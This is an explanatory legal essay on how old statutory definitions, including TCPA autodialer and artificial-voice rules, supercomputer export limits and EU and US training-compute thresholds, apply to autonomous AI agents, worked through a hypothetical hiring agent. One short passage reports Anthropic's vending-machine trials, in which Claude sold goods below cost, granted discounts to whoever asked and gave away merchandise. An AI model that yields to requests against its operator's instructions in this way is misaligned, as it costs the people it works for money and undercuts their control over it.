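# How legal definitions of AI systems apply to autonomous agents

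## What an AI agent is and how a legal definition works

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and using tools with limited human involvement. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, process invoices and screen job applicants. Legislatures wrote most of the laws that might govern this work before agents existed, with telephone dialers, drivers, computer users and scoring software in mind. Applying these laws to an agent requires deciding whether it fits one of those categories.

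That decision usually starts from a statutory definition, the text in a law that sets out what a word in that law covers. The text stays the same until a legislature amends it, even as technology changes, which makes it especially hard to apply to agents. Some definitions depend on what a system can do, and agents become more capable with each new model. Others depend on how closely a human supervises the system, which a company can change quickly by altering a setting. Lawyers and legislators have not settled which kind of test will hold up better over time.

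### How an agent works

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue any text it receives plausibly. On its own, the model only produces text. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to ordinary software that can carry out the instructions it writes and send back the results.

The agent then works in a loop. A user states a goal, and the model writes a plan that splits it into smaller tasks and puts them in order. For the first task, the model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a program and its inputs, for example to search a database, send an email or pay an invoice. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. If the result differs from what the plan assumed, the model can retry, choose another tool, rewrite the plan or refer the matter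 to a person. The loop continues until the model reports success or the software reaches a limit on time or money. An agent can also hand a task to another agent, which runs its own loop.

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) treat the use of tools as the critical difference between an agent and a bare language model. Tools let the system change things outside itself, by moving money or altering a database. They also note that autonomy comes in degrees, from a human confirming every action to a long run of actions that nobody confirms.

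*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office vending machine, with instructions to stock it, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for the specialty drinks that employees liked. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money. A later trial used better models and added a second agent as "CEO", and results in Anthropic's offices improved a great deal. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Both trials date from 2025 and the models are out of date, but the way the agents failed still matters for law, because the losses built up over many small decisions rather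 than from a single mistaken output.

A chatbot, by contrast, answers a request and stops, and a human decides whether to act on the answer. Fixed-rule automation does act without a human, but it follows rules that a programmer wrote beforehand. If a script rejects every applicant without a forklift licence, anyone can open the file and find that rule. An agent told to find a good warehouse worker may apply a criterion that nobody wrote down.

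The word "agent" can mislead lawyers because in the common law it means someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal, who is legally responsible for what the agent does within its authority. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents in this sense, and uses agency law only as a framework for analysing them. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, does not define "agent", but Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most AI agents fall within its broader definition of an "AI system".

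### The hiring agent

Nannini and colleagues describe nine common uses of agents, including recruitment. Their typical recruitment agent screens CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews, drafts rejection emails and conducts first screenings by chat. A version that does slightly more is a good test case for a legal definition.

A company tells its AI agent to fill a warehouse job within three weeks on a budget of $3,000. The agent writes the advert and logs in to job sites with the company's account. Four hundred people apply. The agent ranks them, phones 40 with a synthetic voice, rejects the other 360, buys background checks and proposes one hire. Nearly every step falls under a different body of law. These laws cover automated calls, access to other people's computers, contracts that software makes and automated decisions about people. Each has its own definitions, written at different times.

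The company can run this agent in three settings:

- **Approval of every action.** A human confirms each posting, login, call, rejection and purchase. The calls and rejections alone come to 400 confirmations, so a tired recruiter may well approve the three-hundredth without opening the application.
- **Approval of the final offer only.** The human sees one name. By then the agent has already turned away 360 people, and another 39 have had a phone call that led nowhere.
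- **No approval.** The agent makes the offer itself.

The software is identical in all three settings. So is the outcome for the applicants, unless the human actually overrules the agent.

### What a statutory definition does

A regulation has to establish what it regulates, whom it applies to, where, and from when. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls these the material, personal, territorial and temporal scope. He also distinguishes the sentence that sets the scope ("this regulation applies to AI") from the one that defines the term ("AI means..."). The first sentence works only if the second defines AI well.

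A legal definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the law doesn't need to regulate to achieve its aim, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that the law should cover. A hiring law that covered any software able to put applicants in order would include a spreadsheet that sorts them by surname. One that covered only software making the final decision would miss an agent that rejected 360 people and left the offer to a manager. Schuett traces the rule against over-inclusion to the EU principle of proportionality, under which a measure may not go further than its objectives require. Under-inclusion raises a concern about effectiveness, since a law that misses relevant cases does not achieve its aim. A definition should also be precise, understandable, practicable for those who apply it, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

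Schuett tested existing definitions of AI against these requirements and found them highly over-inclusive and vague. Some were also under-inclusive. If AI means a system that achieves its goals, a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians falls outside the definition, even though regulators should worry about such a car. Flexibility was the only requirement the definitions clearly met, partly because some had lasted for decades. Their age is limited evidence of flexibility, because most served academic purposes, and a definition can last a long time if no court has to apply it.

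Laws seldom rely on the definition of AI alone. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook for legislative drafters, points to companion terms such as "developer", "deployer" and "consequential decision", which often determine who has duties and when. It also reports that drafters copy definitions from one law to another, sometimes whole, with little awareness of the assumptions behind them. For example, a phrase written for military procurement can end up governing employers.

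### Capability, oversight and effect

A capability-based definition classifies a system by what it can do, or by a technical measure used as a proxy for that. For example, part of the definition of AI that Congress enacted in a 2018 defense statute covers systems that can perform tasks requiring humanlike abilities, such as perceiving, planning, learning or moving physical objects.

An oversight-based definition classifies systems by how much a human reviews, controls or can intervene in what they do. The same 2018 statute also uses one for systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight".

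An effect-based definition covers systems according to the decision or harm at stake, whatever technology they use. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2019, took this approach. It defined an "automated decision system" roughly as software whose output makes, or helps to make, a decision about a person. Cavello and colleagues say the bill's scope depends on the impact of decisions, not on technical capability.

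The hiring agent shows how these definitions differ. Its capabilities are the same in all three settings, and a job applicant loses the same job in each. But under an oversight-based definition, the company might fall outside the law by giving a recruiter an approval button, without changing the agent's code. Whether that should exempt the company depends on how the recruiter uses the button, which a regulator cannot learn by inspecting the software.

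Capability-based definitions become outdated. A task that seemed to need intelligence when a legislature wrote the definition becomes routine, and the definition then covers ordinary programs or loses any clear meaning. Cavello and colleagues report that after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, drafters pushed to modify capability-focused definitions to cover systems that generate text and images, while the wording of the Algorithmic Accountability Act needed no update. This is limited evidence for effect-based drafting, because the bill has never become law and no court has had to decide what its wording covers.

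In the closing essay of the handbook, Garcia suggests that some laws should avoid defining AI altogether and regulate the harm directly. His example is early US telecommunications law, which legislators designed for voice calls over dedicated circuits. It was then unclear how that law applied to networks that send data in packets. Garcia's approach suits discrimination or unsafe products, which existed long before AI, but it is less useful to a legislature that wants to regulate the technology before any harm has happened.

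### How courts read an old word against a new thing

However carefully legislators draft a law, cases will arise that they did not have in mind. In the standard example, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park (*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, 1958). The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases that share some features with the standard case and lack others. "Human invention and natural processes continually throw up such variants on the familiar," he wrote. Logic cannot settle these cases, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding them, and Hart accepted that a sound decision draws on some idea of what the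 law ought to be.

The American legal scholar Lon Fuller replied to Hart in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. *Positivism and fidelity to law* (Fuller, 1958) argued that readers of a statute look for the objectives of the whole provision rather than the standard instances of single words. Fuller's counterexample was a working military truck that local people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Hart used the vehicle rule to show that rules have a clear core, while Fuller used it to show that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself.

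The two approaches treat a delivery robot entering the park differently. A judge who starts from the word "vehicle" will compare the robot with a car. It has wheels and a motor and carries goods, but it has no driver or passenger. If the judge starts from the rule's purpose instead, the answer may depend on whether the rule exists to keep out noise, danger or commerce.

American courts today mostly start by giving a statute's words the ordinary meaning they had when the legislature enacted it. In *Wisconsin Central Ltd. v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court considered whether a 1937 tax on railroad workers' "money remuneration" covered stock options. It held by five votes to four that it did not, because "money" had meant a medium of exchange in 1937 and stock was not one. Justice Neil Gorsuch added that although the meaning stays fixed, "new applications may arise in light of changes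 in the world". Electronic pay transfers therefore count as money, even if they were uncommon in 1937. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out that ideas of money itself have changed, from cowrie shells to gold coins and perhaps one day to Bitcoin. Under the majority's approach, a statute can cover an AI agent that its drafters never imagined, but only if the agent has the property that the statute's words described when it was enacted.

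Criminal statutes call for more caution. The U.S. Supreme Court faced Hart's question about airplanes in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), 27 years before he posed it. McBoyle had been convicted under a 1919 law on stolen motor vehicles for transporting a stolen airplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. The law's definition listed cars, trucks and motorcycles and ended with "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Those words literally cover an airplane, but the Court reversed the conviction in an opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. He reasoned that "vehicle" in everyday speech brings to mind something that moves on land, and that Congress had not mentioned airplanes although they were well known in 1919. He wrote that people deserve fair warning of what is a crime, in "language that the common world will understand", and that courts should not stretch the text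 merely because the same policy would make sense for aircraft.

Lawyers call the principle behind this the rule of lenity, though Holmes did not use the term. If a criminal statute remains truly unclear after ordinary interpretation, courts read it in the defendant's favor. A term in a civil statute can therefore cover an unfamiliar technology that a similar term in a criminal statute does not.

The Court of Justice of the European Union gives a law's purpose more weight than American courts do. In a 1982 judgment, quoted in Wikipedia's *Srl CILFIT v Ministry of Health*, it held that courts must read each provision in its context and in the light of Community law as a whole, with regard to its objectives and to its "state of evolution" on the date when they apply it. The phrase refers to the evolution of the law, not of technology, but European courts still look to the date of application,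 while American judges look to the date of enactment. A European court deciding whether a definition covers an agent has more room to consider the definition's purpose, so a company can rely less on the literal wording.

### *Loper Bright* and the updating of definitions

For a long time in the United States, federal agencies, more than courts, interpreted how old legal definitions applied to new technology. A 1984 Supreme Court decision, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, allowed this. Under *Chevron*, a court first looked at whether Congress had settled the precise question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges would have read the text differently. The case concerned the term "stationary source" in air pollution law, which could mean a whole plant or each polluting device inside it. The Environmental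 Protection Agency had changed its reading over the years, and the Supreme Court upheld the latest one.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about fisheries regulation, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Chief Justice John Roberts held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on judicial review of federal agencies, requires judges to use their own judgment on questions of law. Under the ruling, an ambiguous statute has a "single, best meaning", fixed at enactment, and courts can no longer accept a reading just because it is permissible. Earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* remain in force.

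A federal agency that now wants to read a 2018 statute as covering AI agents has to persuade a court that this is the best reading of the text. It may cite *Wisconsin Central* for the point that a fixed meaning can have new applications. Courts may still give weight to the agency's experience, but the Supreme Court found agency readings especially useful when they date from about the time of enactment and have stayed the same since. A reading that an agency adopts to keep up with technology has neither advantage.

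At the oral argument in January 2024, Justice Elena Kagan cited AI as a subject on which Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" and might prefer agencies to fill the gaps, Roll Call reported. She returned to AI in her dissent, asking what rules would constrain its development, in a passage that The New Republic quoted. The majority replied that Congress expects courts to handle technical questions of interpretation, and that judges can still consider the agency's expertise.

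Congress can still let an agency define "AI agent". Roberts expressly accepted that Congress may delegate to an agency the power to give meaning to a particular term, and cited a labor statute that exempts certain care workers "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". A court would then check the limits of the delegation and the quality of the agency's reasoning. Cavello and colleagues give good advice when they tell legislators to get definitions right in the statute, but they go too far in concluding that legislators can no longer hand the task to agencies. The ruling also applies only to federal courts and federal agencies. State courts follow their own rules on deference, and states have written many of the American definitions of AI.

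## Automatic telephone dialers: a 1991 definition that courts first widened and then narrowed

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls made with an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer. Under its definition, an autodialer is equipment that has the "capacity" to do two things. It must be able to "store or produce" the phone numbers it will call, "using a random or sequential number generator", and it must be able to dial them. The definition depends on what the equipment can do and does not mention human involvement. Between 2003 and 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, repeatedly reinterpreted the definition to cover new machines.

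The Act forbids using an autodialer to call a mobile phone, a hospital room or an emergency line unless the recipient has consented or there is an emergency. It also forbids using one in a way that ties up two or more of a business's lines at once. Recipients can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. A company that calls a million mobile phones without consent could therefore owe $500 million or more if its equipment fits the definition.

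The same ban on calls to mobile phones covers "an artificial or prerecorded voice". The Act leaves that phrase undefined.

### The machines behind the text

Writing for the federal appeals court for the western states in *Marks v. Crunch San Diego, LLC*, Judge Sandra Ikuta (2018) described the telemarketing industry Congress faced. Telemarketing sales had grown about fourfold between 1984 and 1990, and more than 300,000 solicitors called over 18 million Americans a day. A single autodialer could call 1,000 phones and play the same recording to each.

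These machines dialed random or consecutive ten-digit numbers without needing a customer list, so they also reached hospitals, pagers and unlisted phones. Businesses often held consecutive numbers, so a machine dialing in sequence could occupy all of a business's lines at once. Some machines kept the line open after the recipient hung up. One member of Congress described a New York mother who tried to call an ambulance for her injured child and found that a computer call on her line would not disconnect.

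The definition's reference to a number generator fits this equipment well. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is An Autodialer?*, Congress also regarded automated and prerecorded calls in general as a nuisance and an invasion of privacy. In 1991 the same machines caused both this broader problem and the narrower one, so the drafters had little reason to choose between the two.

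Telemarketers later moved to predictive dialers, which call people from a stored list. The software estimates when someone will answer and when a salesperson will be free, and times its calls accordingly. A predictive dialer calling a shop's customers is unlikely to reach an ambulance service, but it can still disturb thousands of households.

### How the FCC stretched the definition

The FCC's first rules, in 1992, repeated the statutory definition. In 2003 the agency decided that predictive dialers were autodialers too, partly because the same hardware, with suitable software, could dial numbers at random or in sequence, even if the company only used it with a list. The FCC also thought Congress had wanted to control machines with "the capacity to dial numbers without human intervention", and that a machine dialing thousands of people should not be exempt because it used a list. In 2008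 the FCC confirmed this position in a ruling on debt collectors.

A 2012 ruling went further, suggesting that the source of the numbers did not matter. In 2015, the FCC read "capacity" to include a device's "potential functionalities", meaning what it could do after modification. But the agency said a rotary-dial phone was not an autodialer merely because somebody could in theory rebuild it into one.

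Smartphones were a harder case because anyone can add an app to one in seconds. In *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concluded that the 2015 reading made every smartphone an autodialer. As Ikuta recounts, the court refused to accept that nearly every American was a "TCPA-violator-in-waiting" (the TCPA is the 1991 Act). It also found that the FCC had treated the ability to generate numbers as necessary in some passages and unnecessary in others. The court thought either reading might be permissible, but the agency could not adopt both in the same order. It set aside this part of the FCC's order, which left other courts to work from the text of the 1991 definition.

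### What the human intervention test asked

Meanwhile, the FCC's phrase "without human intervention" had become a separate test of whether a person or a machine did the dialing. The test is easy to apply when someone presses ten digits on a keypad, but harder with marketing software, where people compile the list, write the message, set the time, and press a button. The FCC called dialing without human intervention the basic function of an autodialer, but in 2015 it declined to say that a device must have this feature.

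Courts reached different results largely because they looked at different points in the calling process. Weeks after *ACA International*, a federal court in Nevada held that a "Manual Clicker Application" was not an autodialer, according to The Regulatory Review's *Federal Appeals Court Calls Off Agency's Robocall Ruling* (2018). A person using the application clicks on each recipient to be dialed. In 2020, the Eleventh Circuit, an appeals court in the Southeast, took a similar view of a system in which Hilton employees clicked a button to launch each call.

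*Marks* concerned three text messages that a gym sent to a member over eleven months. A gym employee logged in to a web platform, selected the recipients, wrote the text and chose a time, and the platform then sent the messages. The gym argued that equipment is not "automatic" if it needs any human intervention. Ikuta rejected this because somebody always has to turn an autodialer on. She cited 1991 testimony about an advertisement that compared starting an autodialer to switching on a radio.

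In *Duran v. La Boom Disco* (2020), the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, considered whether a nightclub had used an automatic dialer to send promotional texts. The trial judge had thought the club's platforms involved too much human intervention to qualify, since a person decided when each batch of messages went out. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that clicking "send" on a batch is not the same as dialing the numbers in it.

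These decisions can largely be reconciled by looking at how many calls or messages each click started. Courts usually excluded a system from the definition if a person had to click for every call, but not if one click sent a thousand messages, at least on appeal. The only support for this test in the statute's text is the word "automatic" in the defined term.

### *Facebook v. Duguid* and the comma

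*Marks* also addressed whether an autodialer needs a number generator. Ikuta found the text ambiguous and read it broadly, so that equipment qualified if it could store numbers and dial them automatically. Her best argument was that Congress apparently expected autodialers to dial from lists, because the Act has a consent exception and a company that calls only people who have consented must be using a list. She also noted that Congress left the definition unchanged in 2015 when it amended the Act to exempt calls collecting debts owed to the federal government, which go to known debtors.

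This broad reading risked covering ordinary phones, since they also store and dial numbers. *Unplanned Obsolescence*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, proposed that the FCC adopt much the same reading but limit it to a device's current abilities and exclude ordinary smartphone use. The Supreme Court ruled out this solution in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021).

Noah Duguid had no Facebook account but kept receiving texts warning him that someone had tried to log in to one. Facebook suggested that he had inherited a recycled phone number. Its system automatically sent the warnings to numbers that users had stored and did not generate any numbers itself. The case therefore depended on whether the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" applied to both "store" and "produce" or only to "produce".

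Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the Court, held that the phrase applied to both verbs. A phrase at the end of a list of verbs normally modifies all of them, and the comma before this one supported that reading. She compared the definition to a teacher's rule that students must not complete or check homework "using online homework-help websites", which nobody would read as a ban on homework itself.

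Duguid replied that generators produce numbers and do not store them. Sotomayor agreed that the phrase was odd in everyday speech, but pointed to patents from as early as 1988 for devices that used a generator to store numbers for later dialing. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but distrusted the grammatical argument for it. He thought the homework example works only because readers know that teachers want homework done. His counterexample was a ban on hunting "rhinos and giraffes with necks longer than three feet", where the words about necks plainly describe only the giraffes.

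The Court's argument from context is more convincing. The Act's restrictions on autodialers protect emergency lines, businesses with several lines and phones whose owners paid for incoming calls. Random or sequential dialing put all of these at particular risk. If a device only had to store and dial numbers to count as an autodialer, nearly every modern mobile phone would qualify, and its owner could face damages for an automatic text reply. Sotomayor wrote that this reading would take "a chainsaw to these nuanced problems" when Congress had wanted a scalpel.

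Duguid argued that the definition would not cover ordinary phones because they rely on human intervention. In effect, he proposed using human oversight to limit a broad definition based on capability. Sotomayor rejected this argument in a footnote, writing that every device needs some human intervention, whether a person programs a phone to answer texts or commands a computer to dial at random. The Court declined to take on "such a difficult line-drawing exercise around how much automation is too much".

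Duguid also warned that number generators were a "senescent technology" and that a narrow reading would lead to a great many more robocalls. Sotomayor replied that the separate ban on artificial and prerecorded voices remained in force. She added that if the definition was out of date, his complaint was with Congress, and that the technology's age did not justify departing from the best reading of the text.

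A footnote in the opinion gave plaintiffs some hope. It mentioned a device that uses a random number generator to decide the order in which to call numbers from an existing list, and much marketing software could do something similar. In *Soliman v. Subway* (2024), the Second Circuit called the numbers used for ordering "coding numbers" and held that generating them was not enough, because the equipment has to generate the telephone numbers themselves. Few companies now have any reason to do that, so the definition covers the machines of 1991 but not most of the equipment that replaced them.

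### Artificial voices

The undefined phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" has adapted to new technology better than the definition of a dialer. In its declaratory ruling of February 2024, the FCC confirmed that the phrase covers "current AI technologies that generate human voices". Such a voice is artificial because no person is speaking. A call that uses one therefore needs the recipient's prior express consent unless an exemption applies. The headline of the FCC's announcement (2024) overstated the ruling by declaring AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. As JD Supra explained, the FCC applied existing restrictions to these voices and did not ban them.

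Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) reports that, under this ruling, the restrictions apply even if a live agent is on the call and controls the voice so that it seems to be that person speaking. Bagg, Fowler and Kim's *FCC Issues Declaratory Ruling Prohibiting the Use of AI-Generated Voice in Robocalls* (2024) notes that the FCC also refused an exception for technology equivalent to a live agent. Some callers had hoped that a truly interactive conversation would count as a call from a human being. LexBlog's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Robocalls Unlawful* (2024) concludes that the ruling ruled out that interpretation, "at least under current AI technologies". The word "current" leaves the FCC some room to treat later systems differently.

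The phrase survived because it describes the voice on the line and does not require any particular technology. The Supreme Court had already observed in *Duguid* that the voice restrictions apply regardless of the type of technology used. A court can ask whether a person is speaking without knowing how the software chose or dialed the number.

### Who decides what the words mean

The FCC's rulings carry less weight than they did in 2024. The Hobbs Act requires a party that wants to overturn an FCC order to go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Many courts inferred that a judge in an ordinary lawsuit had to follow the order even if it misread the law. In *Marks*, Ikuta considered herself free to interpret the definition because *ACA International* had already set the FCC's reading aside.

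The Supreme Court rejected the inference in June 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*. McLaughlin, a medical practice, had sued under the 1991 Act over unsolicited fax advertisements. While the suit was pending, the FCC ruled that an online fax service is not a "telephone facsimile machine", and the trial court treated that ruling as binding. The justices held, by six votes to three, that the Hobbs Act did not bind the trial court to the FCC's interpretation. A trial court must interpret the statute itself, giving the agency's view appropriate respect. The decision gives courts in private lawsuits the same independence that *Loper Bright* gave them when they review agencies directly.

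A company sued over AI calls can now ask a judge to disagree with the 2024 ruling. A 1991 Senate report, quoted in *Marks*, would give the company some support. The report criticized automated calls because they "cannot interact with the customer except in preprogrammed ways" and because they deprived people of the chance to slam the phone down on a live human being. An AI agent can hold a conversation and respond to an annoyed recipient, so only the second criticism still applies to it.

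The company has a weaker argument from the text. A synthesized voice was artificial in the ordinary sense of the word in 1991 and still is. The provision on home lines covers using such a voice "to deliver a message", so the company might argue that holding a conversation is different. The provision on mobile phones doesn't include those words and covers "any call". The FCC's reading seems better, especially for mobile phones.

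The FCC also published a proposal in September 2024 that would define AI-generated calls, require callers to disclose them, and remove obstacles to uses that help people with disabilities. The proposal is not binding unless the FCC adopts it.

In October 2025 the FCC proposed to simplify or delete several rules under the 1991 Act, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*. In January 2026 it postponed until January 31, 2027, part of a rule on withdrawing consent, as Advertising Law Updates' *FCC Delays TCPA Consent Revocation Rule, Again* reports. That part would require a business to apply one request to stop calling across its different brands and, in some cases, types of call. An FCC proposal of July 2026 would tighten the requirements for the filings that phone companies make about how they stop illegal calls. The consent requirement for a synthetic voice comes from the statute,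 so it does not depend on any of these measures.

### The hiring agent's 40 calls

The hiring agent phones 40 applicants with a synthetic voice, using numbers from their application forms. Under the old human intervention test, the company's approval setting could have decided whether the agent was an autodialer. If the company required approval of every action, a recruiter would confirm each call, much as the Hilton employees did, and the agent would probably not have counted as an autodialer. If the company required approval of only the final offer, or no approval, the agent would work through a stored list by itself, which would have made it an autodialer under *Marks* or *Duran*. Approving all 40 calls with one click would probably not have changed that, given what *Duran* held about sending a batch.

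Under the usual reading since *Duguid*, the agent is not an autodialer in any of the three settings, because it did not generate the 40 numbers.

The word "capacity" is still a problem, more so for agents than for smartphones, because an agent that can write and run code could produce a random number generator in seconds, without anyone installing an app. Read literally, the definition might cover almost any general-purpose agent with access to a phone line. The Supreme Court did not decide in *Duguid* how far potential abilities count. The Third Circuit, an appeals court in the Northeast, sensibly avoided the problem in *Panzarella v. Navient* (2022) by holding that a caller violates the autodialer ban only if it actually uses the random or sequential generator to make the calls. Under that approach, the company does not violate the ban as long as its agent calls only the numbers on the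 application forms.

Because the calls use a synthetic voice, the Act covers them in all three settings, even if a recruiter approves or listens to each one. The company therefore needs consent. It probably has consent already, because the applicants gave their numbers to hear about the job, and the FCC has long treated knowingly giving out a number as permission to call it. After *McLaughlin*, a court can re-examine that view too. The stricter requirement of written consent applies to telemarketing, and a call about someone's own job application normally does not involve selling anything.

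The company is in a worse position if the agent finds candidates online and phones people who never applied. Forty calls to mobile phones without consent could cost $20,000, or $60,000 if the company acted willfully, for a vacancy with a hiring budget of $3,000. Neither restriction would apply if a human recruiter made the same calls from the agent's list. They would not apply to text messages from the agent either, because *Soliman* also held that a text is not a "voice".

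## From supercomputer export limits to compute thresholds for AI models

Courts argued for years over an autodialer's "capacity" because the 1991 definition gave them nothing to measure. U.S. export law of the same period used a numerical threshold, requiring a license to sell certain countries any computer that could perform more than a set number of operations per second. The European Union, California and New York now identify the most powerful AI models in a similar way, by the number of operations used to train them.

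### A number for supercomputers

The US government set the export limits to keep powerful computers out of foreign weapons programs. However, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, observed that there was no standard definition of a supercomputer, and that a machine that counted as one in 1993 might not count in 1998.

The Commerce Department rated each computer's raw speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). GAO's *Export Controls* explained in September 1998 that this rating did not show how well a computer would run any particular program.

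From January 1996, the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy any computer without a license, while countries such as Iran and Iraq could buy almost nothing. The later rows of the table give the limits for tier 3, a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Date | Speed above which an export needed a license (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
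| 1993 | roughly 200 |
| Until January 1996 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 and February 2000 | in two steps to 12,500 (military) and 20,000 (civilian) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures from 1999 to 2001 come from the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002). The 1993 figure is an estimate based on GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), which reports that the export limit had been revised seven times since 1993 and had risen nearly a thousandfold. Five of those revisions came within two and a half years.

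A 1997 statute, reproduced in *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56*, set the level at 2,000 MTOPS but let the President change it. The President then had to report to Congress on whether other countries could supply such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. Because the statute expressly delegated this power, the President could keep the definition current without stretching the meaning of an old word, which is what the FCC did with "autodialer".

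### Why ordinary machines kept overtaking the limit

The Commerce Department tried to set the limit just above the speed that buyers of concern could already get from other countries. Once manufacturers sold a fast processor in large numbers, the license requirement began to cover ordinary business servers, and the government raised the limit in the definition to exempt them.

The US government sometimes raised the export limit too early. The President's report of December 2001 justified the rise to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available early in 2002. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers listed in the report and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server by May 2002. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the change, and Commerce had not tested it with a formal study.

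Clustering was a more serious problem, because engineers could link many cheap computers, each slow enough to export freely, and run them as one. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory added that clusters were harder to operate than to build. The State and Defense Departments later disagreed about how well clusters could replace a single fast machine.

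GAO also complained that the government had never clearly said which security interests it was protecting at each level of performance. Without that explanation, nobody could tell whether a given increase in the export limit was safe.

In February 2006 the President replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance and set the new limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops. A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. Each operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have decimals. The new measure gave extra weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. The administration said the new measure was easier to calculate and separated special-order supercomputers from commercial systems more accurately.

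The change improved the measurement but did not settle where the limit should be. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) could not establish why officials had picked 0.75. It also found that Commerce had licensed 29 computers under extensive conditions since the limit rose in 2002, and that all but one would no longer need a license. The Defense Department replied that computers become obsolete within three to six years. GAO answered, convincingly, that a machine the US government no longer finds useful may still have military value to another country. A computer fast enough for some weapons work in 1996 could still do that work in 2006, when such computers were much easier to buy.

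### The same method in AI law

AI laws set thresholds for training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, however long the training took. The export rules were instead based on the rate at which a computer could perform operations.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose providers have extra duties. A model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Recital 111 calls this an "initial threshold" that should change with the technology (Mishcon de Reya). The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, still gives the original figure. Commission guidelines, as summarized by Technology's Legal Edge (2025), use a lower threshold of 10^23 operations to help decide whether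 a model is general-purpose at all.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

American thresholds are ten times higher. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 uses the same figure. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). SB 53 also requires "large frontier developers", those with annual revenues above $500 million,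 to publish how they govern their models. Its definitions come up for review every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, and the bill version added a dollar threshold, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

Anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate its training compute. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in its training text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct its parameters. This gives a standard approximation:

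training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than three times the EU threshold and about a third of the American one. To cross the American threshold of 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those parameters.

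### What agents add after training

Turning a model into an agent does not change whether it meets a training-compute threshold, because a search tool, a memory or a company credit card adds no training operations. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that a model with modest ability can become a powerful agent once suitable software surrounds it. He compared the thresholds in the EU, the US and the UK and found that none imposes duties based on computation at run time.

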